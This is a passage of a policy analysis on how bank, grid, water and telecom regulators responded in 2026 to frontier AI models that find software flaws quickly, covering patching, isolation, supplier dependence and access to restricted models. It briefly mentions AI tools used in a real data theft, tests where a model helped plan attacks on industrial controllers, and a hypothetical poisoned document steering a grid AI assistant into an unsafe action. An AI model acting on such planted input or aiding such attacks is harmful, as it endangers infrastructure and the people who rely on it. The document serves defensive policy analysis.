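The Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies put little in writing. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported at the end of May that US regulators had set no formal expectations. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke that month of regular contact with banks of all sizes and a review of regulatory approaches. In June she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banking. New York's state regulator issued more specific guidance in May on extra measures that firms should consider when the cyber threat is unusually high, such as reducing the number of systems an attacker can reach.

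In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. On 29 April it emailed their technology, security and risk chiefs, naming Mythos as an example of models that shorten the time for dealing with risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports this in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, citing a copy of the email that Reuters obtained. OSFI's April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists measures that institutions "can consider", and OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* page says that firms may apply such practices at their discretion. However, the bulletin links each group of measures to OSFI's standing guidelines on technology, suppliers and resilience. A bank can therefore ignore a suggestion in the bulletin, but it must still show that it meets the guideline behind it.

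In July, OSFI published a second, separate bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the risks of the AI that firms use themselves. It is more relevant to operational dependence than the April bulletin, which deals mainly with attacks.

The British statement came from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. A footnote in the FCA version says the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie still advises firms to take the statement seriously. Its *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA will expect firms to apply the existing rules.

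In July the Bank of England went further, warning that progress in AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability from cyber attacks and operational weaknesses, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports. The warning came in the twice-yearly assessment by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. According to the trade body UK Finance (2026), the assessment also confirmed that the Bank would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. The rules for British firms may therefore change after all, although any changes would cover technology in general.

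The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, moved from public appeals to a request with a deadline. In May, board member Frank Elderson urged banks to speed up software updates under DORA (Cygnus, 2026, *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*). That month the ECB also asked banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for flaws, even minor ones.

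Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of each bank the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), gave banks until 31 October to submit a plan with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable. ECB supervisors would then discuss each plan with the bank, follow its progress, and compare the plans to find common problems. Buch also wanted banks to fix weaknesses that earlier inspections had found. To free up staff, she postponed the annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to other supervisory work, including inspections.

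The letter requires banks to produce a plan but leaves them some freedom over what goes into it, because Buch offers most of the specific measures in the annex for consideration. DORA already requires banks to manage technology risk, and Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) describes the letter as a use of that law. A&O Shearman, another law firm, expects national supervisors to make similar demands of the smaller banks they oversee (*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*). The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets are also working with national supervisors to clarify what firms must do under the existing framework, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

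Crisanto and colleagues describe how authorities in Asia issued warnings and formed new groups for cooperation. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) reminded banks to check their defences on the assumption that attackers can work at machine speed and scale. It also led the creation of a task force that shares information about threats. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set up a task force with the Association of Banks in Singapore. In May, Japan's financial regulator and central bank formally asked firms to take short-term measures.

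Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, created a division for targeted "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. These inspections may matter more than another letter because an inspector can check whether a bank has become faster.

### What a bank has to be able to do

The demands are similar enough that one example can illustrate them. Suppose a software maker announces on a Friday evening a serious flaw in a program that many banks use to read payment messages. A fix is available, and attackers may have a working exploit by Saturday.

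Regulators want banks to decide quickly how to handle a security flaw. When one affects a payment service, someone at each bank has to choose between installing a barely tested fix, switching the service off, and leaving it exposed over the weekend. Waiting for a committee that meets on Tuesday means leaving it exposed. According to Crisanto and colleagues, authorities want boards that understand AI and a clear chain of decision-making, so that banks lose less time assessing threats and passing them upwards. Buch wants boards to check whether they have enough money, staff and tools for faster patching, and to update their risk limits. The British authorities add that firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance.

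**Finding the flawed program.** A bank may have installed the flawed program directly or received it inside another supplier's product. The British authorities therefore want firms to be able to identify the outside applications, services and libraries (ready-made pieces of code) in their networks. OSFI focuses on an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations.

This inventory would show which version of a program runs on which machine, so the bank can decide what to fix first. The register of suppliers that DORA requires might show only that the bank buys payment software from a certain company. Buch suggests starting with equipment at the edge of the network and systems that anyone can reach from the internet, then moving to cloud systems and the bank's own data centres, with particular attention to critical internal systems and security tools. She also warns banks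 to plan for attacks that begin inside the network.

All the authorities want firms to install patches faster, though the ECB, OSFI and the British authorities avoid giving a number of days. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British body in which financial firms and authorities cooperate, gave a more concrete estimate in voluntary guidance in June. It expected repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

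Many organisations are far from that. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws identified by the US cyber security agency CISA, down from 38% a year earlier. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen login details in 13%. The figures are not specific to banks, which may do better. They also predate the rise in newly found flaws in 2026.

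A bank can't patch a computer that its supplier runs. Buch therefore wants supplier contracts to cover emergency changes, and wants banks to know whether their suppliers are ready for more frequent flaws and fixes.

**Some systems cannot be patched quickly, so regulators advise isolating them.** Some are so old that their makers no longer support them, and fixes for others may take months. Both OSFI and the ECB recommend segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not open the rest. For instance, a bank could allow an old payment server to exchange data with only two other machines. The authorities also recommend a "zero trust" approach, in which the network checks every user, device and program again even if it is already inside.

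Segmentation delays an attacker but doesn't fix the flaw. An attacker who takes over one of the two permitted machines can still reach the old server. Buch therefore wants banks to replace outdated systems where they can and add other protection to the rest.

**Banks need to be able to rebuild after a break-in.** The HKMA told banks that successful attacks may become more likely, and the ECB wants banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. Banks therefore need tested backups and spare systems. After a serious break-in, a bank may be unable to trust its current machines or its most recent backups, because the attacker may have altered both. It then has to rebuild from clean copies of its software and data.

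A useful measure is a firm's impact tolerance, the longest or worst disruption it is prepared to accept. Suppose a bank sets this at 24 hours for payments. In a test, it takes 6 hours to find a clean backup, 10 to reinstall the systems and 14 to check customers' balances. The recovery works but takes 30 hours, which exceeds the bank's tolerance, so the bank can now spend money on speeding up the balance checks, the slowest step.

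Regulators ask banks to practise together for failures that hit many of them at once. A single bank can usually call its supplier's engineers for help, but if the same flaw hits a hundred banks, they all call the same engineers. Buch's suggested exercises include very fast attacks, the use of zero-days to enter many systems, destructive attacks, and disruption at a cloud company or elsewhere in the supply chain. The HKMA is working with banks on a new way to test how well they respond and recover.

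Such exercises work best when suppliers take part, because the banks' plans can each look sound but depend on the same few people. A supervisor could make the exercises more relevant to restricted models by adding another failure midway through, in which every bank loses the AI model it uses to check code.

### Fast patching and change control

Banks have a formal process for changing important systems, usually called change control or change management. An engineer describes the change and its risks, tests it on a copy of the system, gets approval, and installs it at a quiet time with a way to undo it. Supervisors insist on this process because careless changes cause outages. But they now also ask for repairs within days or hours, which leaves banks less time for these steps.

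A simple calculation shows when testing is worth the wait. Suppose five days of testing would reduce the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.1%, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as an outage. Waiting makes sense only if

5 × daily chance of a break-in × 10 < 2% − 0.1%

The daily chance has to be below about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,600. It may well be higher for a payment website with a publicly known flaw, so the bank should patch the site at once. For a machine deep inside the network that few people can reach, the chance may be much lower, and the bank should test the patch first.

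The answer also depends on what the system does. At a clearing house that every bank needs, an outage might do as much damage as a break-in. The threshold then rises tenfold, to about 1 in 260 a day, and testing is worthwhile much more often. These numbers are illustrative, and no bank knows its daily chance of a break-in that precisely, but they show why a single time limit for all patches would be a mistake.

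The authorities roughly share this view, though they give no calculations. OSFI warns that frequent patching can cause outages and recommends simpler procedures for testing and approving changes. Buch wants procedures that prioritize emergency changes, critical fixes and the most exposed systems while keeping services stable. The British authorities ask firms to repair flaws faster and to limit the risks of doing so.

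None of them tells a bank what will happen if it follows this advice and a hurried patch stops its payments. A manager who expects blame for an outage but not for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet will tend to delay the patch. The Institute of International Finance, which represents financial firms, argues that supervisors should tolerate more planned downtime and treat it as evidence of responsible security, not as an operational failure. This position is convenient for banks, but it would fix a real problem with incentives. Supervisors could limit abuse by accepting only downtime that the bank announces in advance and links to a specific serious flaw.

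### Defence against AI and dependence on it

Nearly all these demands treat frontier AI as a tool for attackers, but several authorities also encourage banks to use AI for their own defence. OSFI warns that institutions without it could fall further behind. The British authorities want firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences, and the ECB supports AI scanning as long as banks assess the risks first and keep people in charge.

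A bank that follows this advice will probably become more dependent on an AI supplier, and the supervisory texts cover that dependence much less. Buch wants banks to check how they manage outside suppliers and to reflect their own use of these models in their risk limits, but she does not ask what they would do if they lost their AI scanner. General rules on suppliers require exit plans, but they developed around cloud companies, which rarely choose their customers or face an order to cut them off.

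The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has come closest to treating this as a separate problem. In a speech on 24 June, an APRA member described frontier AI as a source of cyber, supplier, concentration and sovereign access risk. Sovereign access risk is the risk that a government's decision cuts off a foreign or domestic user's access to a model. The speech came twelve days after the US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

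APRA also asked organisations with early access to share what they learn with others in the industry, which would help banks outside the access programmes. Some supervisors also lacked access to the models they were warning about.

### The FSB's draft practices and its chair's letter

On 10 June the FSB published a draft for comment, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which proposes 12 practices for all types of financial institution. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the first four concern how the whole organisation governs AI, starting with the board's decision on whether and how widely to adopt it. The other eight cover the development and use of an AI system.

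The practices would not bind anyone. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB does not intend them as an international standard and did not write them to deal with frontier AI, although the FSB expects some of them to help. They may still affect what banks do. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects supervisors to draw on them and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with the draft and keep a central inventory of their AI.

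For a bank that uses a restricted model, the most relevant parts concern outside suppliers and AI agents. Crisanto and colleagues combine the draft and earlier FSB guidance in one list. A bank should investigate an AI supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards, and have the right to obtain information from it and audit it. If the supplier reveals little about the model, the bank should test the model more or restrict what it can do. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve any action with serious consequences. The bank should also be able to stop the agent and do the work by hand.

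Manual work is a realistic substitute for some operational uses. If an agent that sorts payment queries stops, staff can answer the queries more slowly. Manual work is much less realistic for defensive uses, because people can't read millions of lines of code as fast as a model can. The list is more useful to a bank for supervising an AI agent than for coping without an AI scanner.

The consultation closed on 22 July. Respondents include the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and several AI companies (FSB, 2026). The FSB (2026) planned to publish the final report in October 2026, and it may differ from the draft.

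At the end of August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He described cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI (FSB, 2026) and called on governments to make the safe and responsible release of models a priority. He asked financial firms for strong response and recovery, and for resilience among the technology suppliers many share.

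Bailey asked governments for more than a bank supervisor can achieve alone. A bank can patch its systems faster, but it has no say in when a developer releases a model or to whom. The FSB has little say either, because its decisions are not legally binding. It promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate.

### New rules or old ones

Existing rules have a practical advantage for supervisors, who can use them immediately. The ECB was able to send its letter exactly three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview because DORA already applied. A new law would have taken much longer. By June Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with a newer model, so rules about a specific model or ability would have needed revision before they took effect.

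A break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 also supports this approach. Crisanto and colleagues describe how one attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. AI did much of the technical work, but ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing the network could have addressed many of the weaknesses the attacker used. If AI mostly helps attackers exploit familiar mistakes, rules against those mistakes are the right place to start.

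The Mexican attack is weaker evidence about Mythos and its successors, because both models used in it were generally available and neither was as good as Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Patching known flaws would not stop an attack through an unknown one, although isolation and recovery would limit the damage.

The main difficulty with relying on old rules is that many organisations were not meeting them. If they repaired only about a quarter of the critical flaws on CISA's list when there were fewer of them, a reminder to be faster may not be enough. In September, an FCA review of several firms found that the discovery of flaws was speeding up more than the firms' ability to respond. Crisanto and colleagues themselves want additions to the rules for AI that acts on its own, including logs of its activity, limits on what it can reach, and reliable ways to stop it.

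Existing rules also depend on supervisors who can enforce them. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that the US government was weakening their ability to do so (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed to cuts in the number of bank examiners, including a plan to reduce the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by 30%. CISA, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws, had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025.

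Her most specific complaint concerned an October 2025 proposal by two federal bank regulators to narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, one of the main grounds on which examiners can act against a bank. Harm to the bank's financial condition would have to be likely, no longer just possible. If a bank has left a serious flaw open for 40 days but no attacker has used it yet, an examiner may be unable to show that a costly attack is likely. AI models are now finding large numbers of flaws of this kind.

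Warren wanted the government to reverse the cuts and write stronger rules on finding and fixing flaws, overseeing suppliers and sharing information about threats. She asked Bessent to answer eight questions by 16 June, including how much Mythos had affected the Treasury's guidance to the regulators on the proposal.

The letter is part of a wider political dispute over bank regulation, and in it Warren also objects to lower capital requirements and weaker stress tests. She gives no example of a bank where examiners missed a flaw because they were short of staff. The regulators also said in their proposal that weak cybersecurity could still count as an unsafe practice. But her argument about enforcement holds even for someone who prefers the old rules, because cuts to existing powers do more damage if supervisors rely on those powers instead of new ones.

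One possible compromise is to keep the existing rules and add numbers to them, such as a maximum time for repairing critical flaws on internet-facing systems. Examiners could check this easily, and a bank's board would know what to pay for. However, a strict deadline raises the risk that one faulty patch causes outages at many banks at once. A supervisor could reduce this risk by letting a few banks install the patch first, or by allowing a bank to isolate a system while it tests the fix.

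Supervisors could find out whether such deadlines are necessary by recording how long banks take to repair serious flaws and comparing the times before and after the 2026 letters. They could start with the ECB's comparison of action plans. If repair times fall quickly, the existing rules are probably strong enough to make banks patch faster, but if the times hardly change, the case for binding deadlines becomes much stronger.

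## What regulators ask of power, water, health and telecoms operators

Regulators outside finance cannot simply copy the demand for faster patching that banks face. A bank can usually fix a serious flaw within days of learning about it if its managers accept the risk of an outage. A water company with the same flaw in its pump controls may wait months for a fix, and then months more for a chance to stop the pumps and install it. Regulators outside finance also often have less power over suppliers, and many of the organisations they oversee are very small.

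### Equipment that runs for decades

Power grids and waterworks depend on operational technology, the computers that open valves, start pumps and switch power lines. A typical device is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and adjusts machinery many times a second. Operators expect this equipment to last for decades. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic para detectar* (2026) cites the trade magazine POWER, which says substations and grid control systems often run on software written before security was a priority.

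Patching a controller usually means restarting it, and a water treatment plant that supplies a city can rarely stop. A hospital has the same difficulty with a scanner that patients need every day and only the manufacturer can update. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from Australia's national science agency, argues that research on AI security often ignores such conditions. Researchers tend to assume controlled tests and models they can inspect, but operators run around the clock, have little time for testing and rely on products they cannot inspect.

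Staff are often scarce as well. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, describes rural utilities where a single IT worker has to keep out foreign governments. The China-linked group Volt Typhoon had access to the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days without disrupting service (T&D World, *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization*). A restricted model could find hundreds of flaws in the systems of a utility this short of staff, but nobody there would have time to sort them.

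Large operators can do more with direct access than smaller ones, which are more likely to benefit through a supplier. Infobae reports that Duke Energy and other US power companies received Anthropic's tools in late summer, after asking for months, and are now building them into their defences. Dragos, which sells security products to power and water companies, has joined Glasswing and uses Mythos Preview on those products, so its customers depend indirectly on Anthropic.

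Attackers also often get in through suppliers. T&D World cites figures for 2024 in which 45% of breaches in the US energy sector involved a third party. Software and IT vendors accounted for 67% of those cases, or about 30% of all breaches in the sector. Yet most sector rules apply to the operator and leave it to manage its suppliers by contract. A town's water company has little bargaining power over a maker of controllers, let alone an AI developer.

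*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in British and EU rules for online platforms, data protection and finance. Regulators hold the user of an AI system responsible, although its developer and the companies that adapt it have much of the knowledge and control. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company knows and can prevent. It does not examine power or water, but its argument should apply at least as strongly to operators with one IT employee.

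### The same flaw in a water plant and a bank

AI can already help attackers target industrial equipment. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. The example below is illustrative, and its dates are invented.

Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in an open-source library that reads network messages, and the flaw lets an attacker take over a machine by sending it an overlong message. A bank uses the library on its payment servers, and a water plant uses it in the firmware, or built-in software, of the controller that sets the chlorine dose.

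| Day | Bank's server | Water plant's controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw, and the library's maintainers start on a fix | The same |
| 10 | The maintainers publish the fix, and the bank finds the library in its inventory | The plant does not know that its controller contains the library |
| 11 | Attackers have a working exploit | The same |
| 14 | The bank has tested the fix and installed it on one server at a time, while the others carry payments | The controller's maker is still checking which products contain the library |
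| 70 | No further work | The maker releases new firmware |
| 100 | No further work | A contractor tests the firmware on a spare controller |
| 160 | No further work | The plant installs it during a planned stop |

The bank is exposed for three days and the plant for 149. If the chance of a break-in is 0.1% a day in both places, the bank's total risk is about 0.3% and the plant's is

1 − 0.999^149 ≈ 14%

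The plant can reduce its risk to the bank's level only by making a break-in about fifty times less likely on any given day. It could take the controller off the internet, let only one engineering computer connect to it, and monitor that connection closely. Bank regulators recommend this kind of isolation for old systems, but at a water plant it is often the main defence.

A further reason for isolation is that many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command they receive. An attacker who reaches one may not need a software flaw, so patching alone would achieve little. The plant can also fit a dosing pump too small to add a dangerous amount of chlorine, whatever command the controller sends.

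Faster attackers change the bank's position more than the plant's. If attackers needed 30 days to turn the published fix into an exploit, instead of one, the bank would have installed the fix long before then, but the plant would still be exposed for 120 days. The plant is probably affected more by models finding more flaws and by more people having the skill to attack controllers.

The example also suggests that a restricted model would do the most good if equipment makers used it before selling their products. If the maker had done so with this controller, the flaw might never have reached the plant. Even if the maker used the model later to release its firmware on day 30, the plant would still wait until the stop on day 160 to install it. This is an argument for giving equipment makers access first, and for asking what they would do without it.

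### CISA's directive and warnings

CISA's clearest response was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone others. Agencies rank each flaw by how exposed the system is, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what a successful attack would let them do (CISA, 2026). In some cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before it installed the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and leaves less time to fix them.

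The directive does not bind water companies, hospitals or phone networks, but CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to follow it, according to AFCEA. Ranking patches suits industrial equipment better than setting a single deadline for all of them, because an operator that isolates a controller reduces its exposure and can reasonably patch it later. The danger is that the operator never installs the postponed patch.

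On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI frameworks that automate several stages of a break-in. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many. CISA said the frameworks let attackers carry out more attacks, faster, using the same methods against the same flaws. It recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, requiring stronger logins and dividing networks, none of which needs a restricted model. Like the break-in at Mexican government agencies, these incidents provide little evidence about attackers who have a model like Mythos.

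The White House wants to share the results of such models more widely. Its Gold Eagle initiative of 14 July uses frontier AI, including Mythos, to send public and private defenders a ranked list of threats and repairs, according to S&P Global (2026). A utility with one IT employee could use a short list more easily than the model itself, but it would still need someone to make the repairs. In September Andrew McClure, who leads the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, appealed to security companies and other private partners to help protect the sector, telling industry that "nobody's coming to save us" (MeriTalk's *DOE Cyber Chief Warns Industry*).

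### Binding rules for the power grid

American power companies face stricter rules than this advice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026) describes one standard, which requires companies to check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to their equipment. If a patch is released the day after a check, the company can wait 34 days before assessing it, and attackers with the newest models may need far less time to exploit the flaw.

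NERC could shorten the interval, but changing a standard takes years. In July 2024 it asked FERC to approve rules for virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several. Those rules take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). At that pace, any standard NERC proposed in response to Mythos Preview would take effect around the end of 2029.

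An alert is much faster. NERC used one in May to address data centres' growing demand for power. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that recipients had to answer 33 questions by August, though they face no penalty for ignoring the seven recommended actions. NERC does not appear to have issued a similar alert about models that find software flaws. Even without penalties, it would be useful to ask companies, for example, which control systems they have checked with AI, which flaws they cannot patch, and who supplies the model.

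On 13 October, FERC staff published a report on the year's security audits of grid companies. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors found that companies increasingly had AI tools in networks covered by the security standards. Most companies controlled these tools, but they differed in how they managed the tools' access to sensitive systems and information. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without triggering the utility's change control.

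The auditors also found affiliates and outside companies controlling several producers' power plants from one place. Each producer had rated its own systems as low impact, but together the plants met the criteria for medium impact. This is similar to the ten-bank problem, because one break-in could affect several plants that each look unimportant. When FERC approved another NERC standard, it noted that a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could do much more harm than an attack on one. The same reasoning would justify asking how many small sites rely on the same AI model.

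NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, a voluntary project to assess AI before utilities use it to run the grid. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes common templates and an open-source toolkit for the assessments. These could help a utility judge its dependence on an operational AI tool, such as one that helps balance supply and demand, but they are less relevant to the loss of a code scanner.

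### General duties in Britain, the EU and Australia

On 1 May Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Australian Signals Directorate joined CISA and other agencies in publishing guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance came a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it covers agents that organisations use themselves. It is likely to influence the standard of care that courts and regulators apply, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). An operator that ignores the guidance could therefore face legal consequences, even though it is not formally binding.

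The binding duties predate Mythos and extend beyond it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, brought more organisations under security rules and extended their duty to report incidents. Britain has its own network security regulations, and a bill to strengthen oversight and make senior managers more accountable was still a proposal when the paper appeared.

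Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors. Operators must register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme that includes suppliers, staff and physical hazards. The Act is not tied to a particular technology, so Australian authorities could probably ask a power or water company to treat the loss of a restricted model as a supplier risk without a new law. The company would have to plan for the loss, but the Act would not give it a right to continued access.

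### AI that operators do not know they use

A company can plan for losing a supplier only if it knows it relies on that supplier. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff without their employer's approval. They interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one organisation reported shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used unapproved tools. Staff often kept using them after their employer provided an approved alternative.

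An engineer may paste network details into a public chatbot, where the company can no longer protect them. A supplier may add an AI feature to a product that the company approved years earlier. After an incident, investigators may have no record of what the AI recommended or who followed its advice. Some participants said that administrators with extensive access to company systems also used unapproved tools.

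The study is good evidence that hidden use is common among these organisations, but weaker evidence of how much work depends on it. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, and the participants described what they knew or suspected about colleagues. The participants reported no major incidents and no use of AI agents or of AI in safety-critical control. The interviews concern public chatbots, which are easier to use secretly than restricted models with identity checks.

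Hidden use of AI by staff still matters, because developers and governments can withdraw public models too, as the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. An operator might learn only after a withdrawal that its engineers had been using the model to write maintenance instructions. Blocking AI tools on company computers helps, but staff can switch to their own phones. An operator could combine network logs with an anonymous survey and ask teams which tasks would take longer without AI. Their answers would show dependence more clearly than a count of banned websites.

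### From a power cut to failed payments

Thapa and colleagues explain how a local AI failure can spread to other infrastructure. In their hypothetical case, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid company's AI assistant uses. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. This strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other tools reuse the same false information and delay the recovery. The review identifies such mechanisms by sorting published research, so a regulator can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often such failures will happen.

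A similar illustration can follow a power failure all the way to payments. Suppose an attacker exploits an unpatched controller and cuts power to a city. A bank's data centre has generator fuel for 72 hours. The mobile phone masts have batteries for 4 hours, and the card terminals in shops have batteries for 8. Because a card payment needs the terminal, the phone network and the bank, it works only as long as the shortest backup:

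min(72, 4, 8) = 4 hours

Even if the bank doubled its fuel supply, customers would be unable to pay by card after four hours, because the phone masts' batteries would run out. Doubling the battery capacity would keep payments going for eight hours, but the phone company would pay for it while much of the benefit would go to banks and shops. Repair crews may also need the phone network to coordinate restoring power, so its failure could prolong the power cut.

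A restricted model could connect these companies in a less visible way. If the grid operator, phone company and bank all check their software with the same model, they could all miss the same flaws and lose access to it on the same day. A map of power lines and phone masts would not show this shared dependence, and neither would DORA's registers, which cover only finance.

Financial, energy and telecoms regulators could find such links by comparing which models their largest firms use and how long each firm's backups last. According to T&D World, energy, communications and finance companies in the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure plan together for major incidents. They could rehearse a power cut in which all three sectors have also lost the same AI model. But neither the alliance, which is voluntary, nor a banking supervisor can make a phone company buy larger batteries.

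## Deciding which organisations get access

A regulator can tell a bank or a water company to find flaws faster, but it cannot give it access to a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. By the summer the US government also had a say, and by the autumn many organisations could apply for access.

### The first banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Within two weeks at least four more large American banks had the model, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried on 20 April. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley confirmed to analysts that their banks had it. Unnamed sources said that Citigroup was testing the model and that Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the start. Several senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European financial institution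 with access.

Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, and one source expected the matter to reach the US Treasury. JPMorgan's lead over its main American rivals was probably short, since Goldman confirmed it had access six days after the announcement. Small American banks and most foreign ones waited much longer, so they had more reason to complain. GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision as saying banks of all sizes were concerned about access.

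Accounts differ on when British banks got access to Mythos. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*, writes that they reportedly received it in April. But GARP reports that Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said at the end of May that access had not yet been worked out. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had agreed in principle to give the banks access but the banks had not settled the terms.

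McCann also reports that Anthropic agreed not to release the model more broadly after requests from the White House. It is unclear whether the requests concerned only a public release or also new Glasswing members. On 1 May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Washington was shaping policy on who could use the most advanced systems. Anthropic did expand Glasswing to about 200 organisations in total on 2 June.

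### Supervisors without the model

The US Treasury was among the organisations waiting for access in April. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reports that the department wanted to look for flaws the model might exploit. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI, which complicated the government's position as a customer.

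The Federal Reserve waited even longer. It lacked Mythos Preview for at least three months after its chair and the Treasury secretary summoned bank chiefs to discuss the model, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 15 July the new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate he was still asking for access to this and other models, for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access", he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got the model later.

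The Fed could use such a model to protect its own critical infrastructure, because it runs Fedwire, the system through which banks send each other large payments. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that advanced models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them sending money.

The Fed also supervises banks. If a bank reports that an AI scan of its payment software found 12 serious flaws, a supervisor with the same model could scan a sample of the code to check whether that number is plausible. Without the model, the supervisor has to trust the bank.

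At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the finance ministries and central banks of the FSB on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. These briefings are a partial substitute for access to the model. A central bank can learn from a briefing what to worry about, but the developer chooses the examples, and the bank still cannot scan its own systems.

A public body with access to the model can test what it can and cannot do, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in April. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that in the institute's tests, Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network but failed completely against operational technology. The institute also warned that its test networks lacked the active defenders a real bank would have. Supervisors needed both facts to decide how urgently to act.

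### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government a role in choosing users but does not require developers to cooperate.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in three steps:

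1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
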